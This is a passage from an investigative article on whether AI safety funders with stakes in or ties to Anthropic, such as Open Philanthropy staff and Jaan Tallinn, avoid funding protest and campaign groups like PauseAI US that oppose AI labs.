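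None of this gave him a flattering view of his new employer. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, and that he could do useful work there.

His account makes it unlikely that people at Open Philanthropy overlooked the problem. It also shows how someone can share almost every belief that motivates the protesters outside Anthropic and still decide that joining the company is the best response. A grantmaker who reasoned the same way might reject a protest group in good faith. An outsider could not tell from the rejection alone whether it came from good judgement or from having many friends at Anthropic.

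### What the conflict-of-interest policy requires

American tax law does little to regulate conflicts of this kind, but Coefficient Giving has its own rules. Its public *Conflict of Interest Policy* summarizes a fuller internal document and mostly concerns the staff who investigate and recommend grants.

Each of these grant investigators keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, professional mentors and anyone who supports them financially, and they must update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults the organisation's leaders and recommends a remedy for each conflict. Sometimes telling the people who approve the grant is enough. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the grant or the investigator withdraws. At the start of each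 investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

Coefficient Giving allows staff to own individual stocks, but they may not trade in companies on a restricted list or use inside information. The policy summary does not name the companies on the list, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was added when it went public. Carlsmith mentioned that he already held various AI-related stocks when he moved to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, because a director's duties can clash with their job, and suggests that they act as observers instead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary did not include this advice. The advice would not directly cover a company board seat like Muehlhauser's, which would fall under a general instruction to bring any other conflict to the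 legal team.

No relationship, even a marriage, triggers automatic recusal. The lawyers decide case by case, considering how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or appear, and whether a suitable alternative reviewer is available. This flexibility is useful in a small field, where the best-informed person often knows the applicant. But if many staff have friends at Anthropic, there will be few alternative reviewers, so the lawyers may let people with conflicts take part when conflicts are most common.

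Coefficient Giving publishes the summary but not the lists or the remedies. A group it turns down can't find out whether the person who assessed its application has a partner at Anthropic, or whether anyone recused themselves.

The policy also seems designed mainly to prevent favouritism towards applicants. The 2025 version gave the example of a staff member whose spouse was an executive at a grantee. An application to campaign against Anthropic raises the reverse problem, because the investigator's friends may work for Anthropic rather than the applicant. The rules are broad enough to cover this if the investigator thinks to declare it. Investigators must also list past employers, but one who hopes for a job at Anthropic would have to recognise that hope as an "other interest" and tell the legal team.

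### Where recusal stops working

Recusal works well when one person has a tie and their colleagues do not, but it does not remove a bias that the whole office shares. Suppose one reviewer marks a protest group's application down by 20 points out of 100 because his wife works at the lab the group is attacking. His colleagues each mark it down by 10 because they respect the lab and know people there. If he steps aside and a colleague scores the application instead, the deduction falls only from 20 points to 10. Adding more reviewers from the same office would not help, since they all lean the same way.

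There is some reason to think Karnofsky's influence was of this shared kind. In his farewell, Berger credited him with doing more than anyone else to establish Open Philanthropy's culture, values and institutional views, and with recruiting and training a generation of its leaders. Keeping him out of grant decisions after 2023 could not undo that influence. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith similarly argued that the social and professional surroundings of the company's staff distort their views far more than their shares do. Another reader rightly objected that people are poor judges of what influences them, though this applies to friendships as much as to shares.

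However, a view that a whole staff shares need not be a bias. People who know Anthropic well may think well of it because they have seen how it behaves, and may doubt that protest works because they have studied other campaigns. Open Philanthropy has funded campaigns that pressed companies to switch to cage-free eggs, and Carlsmith recalls being astonished at how much good its early funding seemed to have done. A general distaste for confrontation therefore can't explain reluctance to fund it against AI labs, though a belief that labs respond differently from egg buyers could.

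Open Philanthropy could test a shared view by letting people who don't share it make some of the grants, as it has in other fields. Berger describes a $150 million programme, partly financed by another donor, that gave money to outside grantmakers for work beyond Open Philanthropy's own programmes. A much smaller fund for campaigns against labs, run by people with no ties to any lab, would avoid the problem of a shared view, which recusal cannot solve.

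Such a fund would still need the donors' consent. Berger said that by early 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna were taking a larger part in some decisions that staff had recently made alone. The conflict rules apply to "team members", and it is unclear from the public summary whether that includes Moskovitz and Tuna, who can turn down a recommendation.

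## Jaan Tallinn: investing in labs and funding their critics

Tallinn lets outsiders choose where much of his AI safety money goes. Some of them think the labs should stop building more powerful AI, and his grants have gone to protesters and campaigning lawyers. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round and has publicly defended that investment. His grants are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether owning part of a lab makes donors unwilling to fund its opponents.

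### His stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. He was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020). The sale ended his DeepMind investment, so it no longer gives him an obvious conflict of interest. A protest outside Google DeepMind's offices would not lose him money unless he owns shares in Google's parent company.

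Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A in May 2021, which valued the company at $1 billion, as one person who turned down the chance to invest remembers it. The day after its listing, Anthropic was worth about 1,100 times that. If Tallinn invested $20 million and later share issues cut his percentage by three-quarters, his stake would then have been worth about $5.5 billion. These inputs are guesses, but almost any plausible ones give a sum far larger than everything he has donated through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

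Accounts differ on whether Tallinn was a board director, a board observer or only an investor at DeepMind and Anthropic. Kahn mentions no board seat at DeepMind. Anthropic named him as lead investor when it announced its Series A and didn't mention a seat, though companies often don't announce observers. The difference matters because a director would have owed Anthropic the same duty of loyalty that Muehlhauser did.

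### Money the founders could have found elsewhere

In 2025, Tallinn answered a critic who had written that safety-minded investors helped Anthropic get started. He summed up his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said he was open to improving it. He argued that prominent founders can raise money without him, that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs his donations most if AI moves fast.

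Tallinn thinks that if he had declined to invest, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the founders. They had funded several other companies started by people from OpenAI. His critic agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars even in the year before ChatGPT.

The company's early funding rounds support Tallinn less than they seem to, because they don't show what ordinary venture capitalists would have paid. Safety-minded investors were prominent in the first round, and another, Bankman-Fried's FTX, supplied most of the money in the much larger second round.

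Tallinn also believes that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money differed from the venture capitalists' because he was patient and was known for worrying about AI. He accepts that investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, though he isn't sure. Another participant in these debates went further, arguing that much of the early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, and that their approval therefore accounts for a large part of its value.

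This argument is about whether Tallinn sped up AI by investing, not whether his shares give him a conflict of interest. Even if Anthropic would have raised as much money without him, he would still own the shares, and a successful campaign against the company could still cost him a lot of money.

### Giving that grows with wealth

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) published totals allow a rough check on Tallinn's claim that he gives more as he gets richer. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* added up to $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $42.3 million in 2023. The 2024 rounds came to $24 million, and a committee that picks grants without taking applications added $16.6 million. The 2025 total was $34.9 million. Most of the money was Tallinn's, but other donors supplied a small part of some rounds.

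The main round of 2026 was far bigger, at $63.6 million according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Moskovitz had joined as a second funder. The fund's grant list shows two sums for each grant he and Tallinn shared. If the sums are in the same order as the donors' names, Tallinn's part was about $34 million and Moskovitz's about $29 million.

Tallinn gave much more through SFF in 2023 than in 2020, and has given roughly the same each year since. Anthropic's value has risen many times over since early 2025, but his grants have not jumped to match. The comparison is loose because he says about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's list. He also named cryptocurrency prices as one limit on his giving, and in 2020 he told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency.

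Bitcoin and Ether seem likely to have paid for more of his past grants than his Anthropic shares did. This weakens one reason to suspect those grants, because a donor whose current budget comes from elsewhere can annoy a lab this year without having to cut next year's grants. In the longer run, though, the shares may well be most of what he has to give. His claim will be easier to test once he can sell freely. If the listing has made him several times richer, his giving should rise roughly in proportion.

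### Money for a fast-moving future

Tallinn's remaining argument is that AI shares work as a kind of insurance. If AI progresses fast, the danger comes sooner, but the shares also soar, so he has the most to spend when safety work is most urgent. If it progresses slowly, the shares may disappoint, but the world has more time and needs his money less. Ordinary investments don't offer this protection, so a donor who avoided AI companies altogether would have relatively little to give if AI progressed fast.

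The shares work as insurance, however, only if Tallinn can sell them in time. When someone asked whether he had taken any profit from Anthropic, and whether he expected to before a catastrophe, he called illiquidity, or the difficulty of selling an asset, "a big constraint to my philanthropy". He conceded that if powerful AI is very close, his policy "does not work too well".

This is a serious concession, because the case for the policy is strongest in the same fast-moving future. The listing should soon remove most of the difficulty, but money buys less the later it arrives. A billion dollars can hire existing researchers away from other work within months, but training new ones or building a campaign takes years.

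Although Tallinn did not draw this conclusion, a donor who accepted the insurance argument would willingly fund calls for a general pause but hesitate to fund a campaign against Anthropic alone, even if he cared nothing for his personal fortune. If protesters persuaded governments to halt the whole industry, Tallinn's shares would crash, but by his own reasoning his donations would also be much less necessary, so he should accept the loss fairly calmly. A campaign that crippled Anthropic and left its rivals alone would be worse for him, because AI would advance at nearly the same speed and he would have less money to spend on making it safe.

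### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in the same round. He did not want to add to the risk from AI or to signal that starting another lab was a good idea. Anthropic had invited people from effective altruism and related circles to invest, and he suspected that the company wanted their implicit endorsement.

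Dai considered a kinder explanation, that the founders wanted safety-minded people to hold them to account. But as he recalls the terms, people like him would have invested through a separate company whose manager cast all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He believed it, but pointed out that some arrangements pass the votes on to the investors.

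Dai had another reason, which bears directly on the charge against donors. He wanted to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech". He worried about what he would come to believe, and disclosure would not have prevented that.

Tallinn said the example was a fair criticism if one asks which policy everyone in a similar position should follow, rather than what a single investor's choice will change. Each safety-minded investor can truthfully say that the founders would manage without him, yet together these investors can supply most of a funding round. Dai doubts that different people's decisions are linked closely enough for this reasoning to apply, so he relies instead on ordinary ethics and a wish to avoid conflicts of interest.

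On the same guesses as before, $1 million invested in the Series A would have become about $275 million, all of which Dai could have given to safety work. His case shows that at least one well-informed person saw the danger of bias in 2021 and judged it serious enough to count against a very attractive investment, which he declined. It doesn't show that donors without shares fund bolder campaigns, because Dai is not a large grantmaker and has no comparable list of grants. He first discussed the refusal publicly in 2023. Until then he had thought that doing so would be bad manners, because he had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from a private document.

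### Publishing concerns before investing

Tallinn's critic suggested a compromise between investing quietly and refusing to invest. An investor who thinks a start-up might do more harm than good, but expects others to fund it anyway, could publish those worries before investing. Engineers deciding whether to work there would know what to look out for, and outsiders could hold the executives accountable for addressing them.

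Such a list would also help with bias, because people could compare the investor's later conduct with it. If Tallinn had written in 2021 that he would oppose Anthropic if it started racing its rivals, people could judge his grants against that promise. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a change of mind came from new evidence or from owning the shares.

Founders might refuse the money. One person who discussed Dai's decision thought that founders usually ask investors, implicitly, to say nothing bad about the company, and that investors who do so lose their place in later rounds. This is less of a problem for whoever leads a round, so Tallinn was presumably in a better position to insist than anyone else who bought Anthropic shares that May.

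Tallinn agreed that investing can look like approval. This had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known pessimists about AI. He still did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest. He did not promise to publish his concerns, and replied that he could not remember ever worrying that a start-up outside AI would do net harm. That helps explain why investors don't usually publish such concerns, but the proposal was meant for AI companies.

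### How the S-process makes grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sets out the steps, which begin with a panel of outside grant evaluators called recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve. Six sat on the main track, three on a track with a special interest in fairness, and three on a track with a special interest in freedom.

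Each recommender enters estimates into the software of how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. The value normally falls as the sum rises, since a group may need its first $100,000 to survive but spend its tenth on a nicer office. Economists call this relationship a marginal utility function. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn meanwhile enters similar numbers for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to rely on each of them. The software then simulates how the money would be distributed, and he can make final adjustments.

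Suppose one recommender would give the first $100,000 to a protest group and the next $100,000 to a research institute, while a second recommender would give the protest group nothing. If Tallinn lets the first recommender direct $200,000 and the second $300,000, the protest group still gets $100,000. The group could easily get nothing from a committee that decided by majority vote, or from one that averaged everyone's scores and funded only the top few applicants.

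Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, got $516,000 in the 2025 grants. The freedom track supplied $504,000 of it, the six recommenders on the main track $12,000, and the fairness track nothing. An enthusiastic minority of recommenders can therefore win a campaigning group a large grant, which helps with the problem of an office where everyone leans the same way.

### Who has the final say

The S-process has no firewall to keep Tallinn out of decisions that his Anthropic shares could bias. He decides how much weight each recommender gets, and he makes the final funding decision. In Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the system, says a funder can look at the simulated results and then give the full amount, a fraction of it or nothing. Habryka considers this a selling point because rich people are more willing to try a process they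 can walk away from.

Tallinn could easily use this power without outsiders noticing. SFF publishes how much each track recommended for every grantee, but it says the final figures reflect both his numbers and the recommenders'. If he had halved a grant to a group attacking Anthropic, outsiders would see only the smaller sum. SFF could fix this by publishing the results both with and without his adjustments.

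The choice of recommenders is somewhat reassuring. They change regularly, and in 2025 they included Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI worldwide. Someone anxious to protect his shares would be unlikely to let these two recommend how to spend part of his budget. MIRI received $1.6 million that year, nearly all of it recommended by the freedom track, and neither man was on that track.

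Other ties cast more doubt on SFF's independence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served on the freedom track, had received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn the year before. Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether they have ties to a lab. According to SFF's website, a software engineer on its small management team was due to join a fellowship programme at Anthropic in 2026. Nothing suggests that any of them favoured Anthropic, but SFF is less separate from the labs and from its main funder than the phrase "independent assessors" on its website implies.

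### The grants to campaigning groups

The table lists Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants to groups that pressure labs through protest, law, hostile publicity or campaigns to halt their work. The figures come from SFF's list, and Tallinn is the funder unless marked otherwise. An asterisk marks figures that include a matching pledge, which he pays only if the group raises money from others.

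| Group | Kind of pressure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Protests and campaigning for a pause | – | – | $1,017,000, plus $480,000 from Moskovitz |
| PauseAI Deutschland | The same, in Germany | – | – | $38,000 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal advocacy | $278,000 | $150,000* | $459,000*, plus $553,000 from Moskovitz |
| Legal Safety Lab | Legal advocacy | $29,000 | $101,000 | $771,000* |
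| Encode | Campaigning for regulation | $50,000 | $516,000 | – |
| The Midas Project | Watchdog reports and publicity | $31,000 | – | – |
| AI Lab Watch | Public scoring of labs' safety practices | – | $371,000 | – |
| MIRI | Campaigning for a worldwide halt | $54,000 | $1,607,000* | – |

Which groups belong here is partly a matter of judgement. MIRI also does research, and Encode spends much of its time on legislation that isn't about any one company. PauseAI US, which is involved in a separate dispute over funding, does not appear on SFF's list.

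Counted this way, Tallinn's grants to campaigning groups come to about $5.5 million over three years. They made up about 2% of the main round in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 7% of his own part of the 2026 round. These percentages are small, but they grew over the same period as the value of his Anthropic stake. Excluding matching pledges, the $1 million for PauseAI Global was his fourth-largest grant of 2026. A donor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to make a protest movement one of his biggest grantees.

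All his grants were for general support, so the groups could choose their own targets and criticise Anthropic without asking him first. Groups hoping for another grant may still hold back criticism.

None of the eight groups works only against Anthropic. PauseAI Global and MIRI want the whole industry to stop, while the Midas Project and Encode are best known for opposing OpenAI. AI Lab Watch did score Anthropic, but alongside its competitors. This pattern fits a donor who took the insurance argument seriously, but it also fits an unbiased donor, since very few groups exist to fight Anthropic in particular. The grants are good evidence that owning shares has not stopped Tallinn from funding confrontation with labs in general, but little evidence of how he would treat a well-run campaign aimed specifically at Anthropic.

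Moskovitz gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global after he and Tuna had given away their Anthropic shares. Giving away the shares may have made him freer to fund protest, but his growing alarm about AI would explain the grant equally well, as would his decision to let someone else's recommenders choose the recipient.

### A block on early grants to advocacy groups

SFF also makes speculation grants, which are advances that groups can receive before the slow main round ends. Habryka told Chen that SFF's managers had blocked these grants for all advocacy organisations, apparently in the 2026 round. About 25 groups had expected the money, and he guessed that the delay affected between $3 million and $10 million. He also called SFF generally risk-averse and said it permanently bans applicants for anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke by a fictional character.

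Habryka is not a neutral witness, because he was planning a rival to SFF at the time and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, one of SFF's largest grantees. His account concerns SFF's managers, and he did not accuse Tallinn of ordering the block or connect it to Anthropic. Legal caution would explain the block at least as well as a link to Anthropic would. PauseAI Global later received nearly $1.5 million in the main round, so the managers' caution did not end in a refusal for that group, at least.

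But a delay can harm a small campaign, which may have to lay people off or miss the vote it was formed to influence. The delay also shows a limit of relying on outside recommenders for grants, because the people who run the process write its rules. A rule against early money for advocacy can weaken campaigns against labs even if no one rejects their applications.

### His own calls for restraint

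Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in March 2023 he signed its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. This included Anthropic, so he was asking a company he had invested in to hold back its main product. Like Moskovitz's criticism of the AI race, the letter applied to every company and would not have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. In October 2025 the institute went further and organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

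His published grant priorities are similar, and have included liability laws, labelling rules, data centre certification, limits on the speed of AI development and a global off-switch. The critic who questioned him in 2025 found these too soft. He thought companies would welcome complicated schemes and then work around them, and he suggested funding local coalitions to block new data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he passed the criticism on to the people revising it. SFF's recommenders sometimes support work outside his priorities.

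He is also funding an idea that depends on the labs' goodwill. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's sister company is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier labs check one another's security before releasing new models. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it, almost as much as he gave to all the groups in the table over three years.

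## PauseAI US and the claim that it was refused money to protect Anthropic

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has made the most direct accusation against a funder in this dispute. She says Open Philanthropy turned her away in 2023 because it serves Anthropic's interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave nearly $1.5 million in 2026 to PauseAI Global, which shares her group's name and cause but is a separate legal entity with its own staff and budget.

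### What PauseAI US does

Elmore organised effective altruism groups at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and then studied wild animal welfare at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She left in 2023 to campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. She took the word "pause" from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause, but she wants one that lasts until development is safe. PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to bring about such a pause.

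PauseAI US protests outside the offices of AI companies, and it advertised a protest at Anthropic for 22 November 2024. By then its organising director, Felix De Simone, had spoken to 16 congressional offices about the risks of AI. The group also hoped to be a plaintiff in lawsuits that friendly lawyers were preparing against AI companies. More recently it has described its work as media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying.

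Elmore doesn't expect to win a treaty soon. She thinks most of the benefit will come from making milder safety measures look reasonable by comparison, as radical groups in other movements have done for moderate ones. PauseAI US has three staff and a projected budget of $440,000 for 2026.

### What she asked for in 2023

Elmore (2023) argued in a July proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pay for charitable projects, that AI safety groups were trying to persuade labs and officials in private with no public pressure behind them. She wrote that animal welfare groups that negotiated with companies over cage sizes had depended on louder groups, such as PETA, that said plainly what they believed.

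Several people had told her they were afraid to do things AI companies disliked. They thought the companies might stop cooperating with their own organisations or with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

She approached Open Philanthropy in the same year. She says that its staff would not explore a pause as a policy or as a campaign goal, and that the reasons they gave her were nonsensical. She has not said what those reasons were or how much money she wanted. It is also unclear whether she formally applied in 2023 or only had conversations.

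### How her explanation changed

In the Manifund proposal, Elmore attributed the field's reluctance to its training and strategy. She thought the field's relationships with the labs were worth maintaining, and offered to do the public campaigning herself because she had no such attachments.

In late 2024 Elmore asked readers of the EA Forum to vote for PauseAI US in an election to divide a pot of donations. She told them that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons". She didn't explain the phrase, which could refer to party politics, a reluctance to fund political work of any kind, or a wish to stay friendly with the labs.

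In June 2025 she gave a different reason in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a running page of short posts. She complained that influential people in San Francisco and Washington were denying her grant applications because they disliked protests. She did not name Open Philanthropy in that passage, but she did mention people who worked for Anthropic or sat on its "fake board".

When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, she commented publicly, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. Around the end of that year, she wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had lied to her in 2023 and had tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea. She said she now knew they had done this because they served Anthropic's interests. In a reply to a reader, she said that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win.

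The four explanations don't contradict one another. A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic might well also find protest distasteful and call its reasons political. But Elmore's charge became much more serious over two and a half years, and she published no new evidence for it. "Now know" implies that she had learned something, but she did not say what. Karnofsky and Carlsmith joining Anthropic in 2025 would have made anyone in her position more suspicious, but it can't show why somebody refused the funding in 2023.

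Elmore also didn't say that Open Philanthropy was protecting its donors' shares. Someone can want Anthropic to win because they think some company will build very powerful AI and would prefer that a careful one did. Many people in AI safety believed this in 2023, including people with no money in Anthropic. If Open Philanthropy refused for that reason, Elmore would be right that the refusal served Anthropic, but it wouldn't be an example of donors' shares influencing a funding decision.

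### Who did pay

Elmore began with gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from individuals and a grant from the Lightspeed programme. In 2024 PauseAI US received several of SFF's speculation grants, which are early advances, but nothing in SFF's main round. Without a main-round grant, it had money only until the end of the year. PauseAI US isn't named on SFF's published list, perhaps because Manifund was handling the group's donations while it waited for its own charitable status.

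An emergency appeal then raised $100,000. PauseAI US lists twelve donations, ranging from $50 to $90,000. The largest was one bitcoin from Greg Colbourn, who wrote on the appeal page that the large funders were still concentrating on technical research that would not succeed in time. Another donor on the page thought public advocacy was underfunded partly because of potential funders' ideology.

Elmore was more positive about PauseAI US's finances by the time she accused Open Philanthropy. She said the group had many funders, including SFF and the Future of Life Institute, and was probably healthier than charities that took all their money from Open Philanthropy and one other fund. So the refusal had not silenced her, although it had taken up her time and almost led the organisation to lose its staff in 2024.

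The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group, published on 12 May 2026, to raise public awareness and build community engagement. The grant would cover nearly half of the group's projected budget for the year. It may not have been the institute's first, since Elmore had already named the institute as a funder of both PauseAI US and PauseAI Global.

### The Future of Life Institute's own investments

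If the institute also owned AI shares, its grant would count against the idea that owning them stops a funder from paying for protest. A remark by Tallinn suggests that it might have. While defending his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, he said the institute's policy was similar to his own. He has sat on its board since the early years, so he is in a position to know.

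The institute's accounts show no such shares. Most of its wealth came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. It had net assets of $537 million at the end of that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2022 it granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $151 million on its investments. It had less than $1 million invested by the end of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record the sale of $3.7 million of investments and list none at the end of the year.

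However, the institute now depends mostly on another organization's investments. Of its $45.4 million income in 2025, $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity that is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board. Much of this money probably came from Buterin originally, because the foundation took in $163 million in 2022, the year the institute gave so much away.

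Siviq reports from the foundation's tax return that it had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, including $129.5 million in publicly traded securities. None of these securities can have been Anthropic shares, because Anthropic was not yet listed. They could have included shares in Google's parent company or Microsoft, which nearly any broad share fund holds. The other $18 million might have been cash or included stakes in private companies. What the foundation bought after 2022 is also unknown. Tallinn's remark could refer to holdings within that $18 million or to later purchases.

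The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that the institute's work is paid for by funds functioning as an endowment, but doesn't name the investments. It also says that the institute accepts no donations from Anthropic or any other AI company. However, a charity could refuse donations from a company and still own shares in it.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and is one of the institute's five directors. He takes part in its decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. A charity with a major Anthropic shareholder on its board has therefore funded a group that pickets Anthropic, though whether he voted on the grant is not public. The grant was small for the institute, which gave other charities $26.7 million in 2025.

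### Open Philanthropy's side

Open Philanthropy never published its reasons for turning Elmore down. The closest thing to an explanation is a set of forum posts by Luke Muehlhauser, written before she made her full accusation. He was replying to more general complaints about what his organisation would and wouldn't fund, and he stressed in one post that he was giving his own opinion.

He had thought since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under conditions close to today's, it would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, although he was less sure once he allowed for other people's views. He wrote that those who were more certain should be encouraged to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will.

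But he also thought that loud argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of sight. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI law, export controls on chips, and the labs' own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. He thought public argument was a small, though perhaps necessary, part of the work still needed.

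A person who held these opinions could turn down a protest group in good conscience, but the opinions don't make refusal inevitable. If political will is the main thing missing, a group that tries to create it has a fair claim to at least a small part of a very large budget, and PauseAI US costs less per year than many single research grants. Muehlhauser's examples also include the voluntary rules that labs write for themselves, which Elmore would consider a symptom of the problem.

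Some readers doubted that people who depended on Open Philanthropy felt free to criticise the labs. Muehlhauser answered with a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised them. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that the colleague had gathered examples that were easy to find without trying to make them representative.

A reader soon questioned why the list included two journalists from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The reader also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, because the centre had for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money over conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again, which the reader accepted.

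Despite two wrong names, the list is some evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy punished all criticism of labs. It is weaker evidence against Elmore's charge. An employee's post criticising a company is much milder than the work of a group that exists to stop the company's main business, so tolerating such posts is little evidence that Open Philanthropy would be willing to fund such a group.

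Which lab a group criticises also matters. Habryka argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy no longer minded attacks on OpenAI, since it had no goodwill left there to protect. He thought criticising Anthropic was slightly risky. In his view, mixed praise and blame was acceptable, but telling the company that it was harmful and should stop, as PauseAI US does, was not. Habryka was writing partly from what he had heard, and his own organisation could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, so his account is better treated as a lead than as a finding. He also did not consider Anthropic the main problem, because he thought concern for reputation distorted other areas of the funder's work more.

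Coefficient Giving does not appear to have answered Elmore or published any position on protest or pause groups since. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and more than doubled the amount from donors other than Good Ventures. Having more donors to approach would make it easier for Coefficient Giving to recommend a group that Moskovitz and Tuna disliked.

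### The explanations against the dates

Open Philanthropy declined to fund PauseAI US while Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares personally, which is consistent with the accusation. But the couple probably didn't make the decision. Habryka, a critic of the arrangement, says that in those years Good Ventures almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. If a proposal from Elmore never reached the donors, staff turned it down, and the shares could have mattered only if staff guessed that the donors wanted their investment protected. The stake was also a small part of the couple's wealth. Even at its later value of $500 million, it was about a sixteenth of what Good Ventures Foundation alone held in mid-2024.

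The staff's own ties to Anthropic are more likely than the shares to have influenced the decision. Karnofsky was stepping back from the AI grants during 2023, but Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board that year, and his team would most naturally have considered a pause campaign. Nobody has said publicly whether the request reached his team or whether he took part in the decision.

A funder could doubt that protest works without having a hidden motive. In 2023 Elmore was a single organiser with no record in politics, asking for money to do something few people in the field had tried. The policy also had respectable opponents, including the researcher Carl Shulman, who had declined to sign the six-month letter. In the discussion on her page, Elmore said Shulman had recently told her he meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. A reader replied with a long quotation in which Shulman said that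 a pause would be far more useful later, when more was at stake, and that political capital was better spent on other measures for now.

This would explain a refusal to fund her, but it doesn't explain as well a refusal even to explore the policy, if her account is accurate. A funder unsure whether a pause would help could have paid someone to find out.

Elmore thinks such doubts are partly self-fulfilling. She says effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss her. Open Philanthropy's funding of cage-free egg campaigns shows that it was willing to put pressure on companies, but Elmore sees such campaigns as the moderate half of the animal welfare movement. Open Philanthropy could have supported them while avoiding anything resembling PETA.

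Concern for reputation fits what other critics say about Open Philanthropy. One of them, who knew AI policy, had seen it try to restrain several efforts to explain AI risks bluntly to policymakers. As this critic understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced and the possible damage too great. It would have had the same objections to Elmore in 2023, even if nobody there had considered Anthropic. Politico's articles that October about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington must have made it more careful.

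Some later events would have reinforced such worries but can't explain the first refusal. In February 2024 PauseAI US protested at OpenAI over its work with the Pentagon, and the press release wrongly said the company had changed its charter when it had changed a usage policy. Elmore corrected the mistake, but one of the protesters, Mikhail Samin, complained that the final message still misled people into thinking OpenAI was building military technology. She has also had to distance herself from Stop AI, whose founders she says she removed from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and disrupt events. At least one critic confused the two groups and had to apologise.

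The donors' party politics is the explanation that fits least well. Muehlhauser confirmed in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He disputed the claim that it avoided anything even slightly to the right, and said that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. PauseAI US calls itself bipartisan and lobbies both parties. Elmore may have meant something like this by "political reasons", but she has not said so in anything she has published, and Good Ventures announced its withdrawal from several causes only in 2024, after she was first refused money.

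Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global $480,000 in 2026, bypassing Coefficient Giving, which helps a little in choosing among these explanations. He may have changed his mind since 2023, but a donor who firmly objected to protest, or strongly wanted to shield Anthropic from it, would be unlikely to fund it on that scale. At least for the later years, the staff's judgement is therefore a more likely obstacle than the donors' financial interests.

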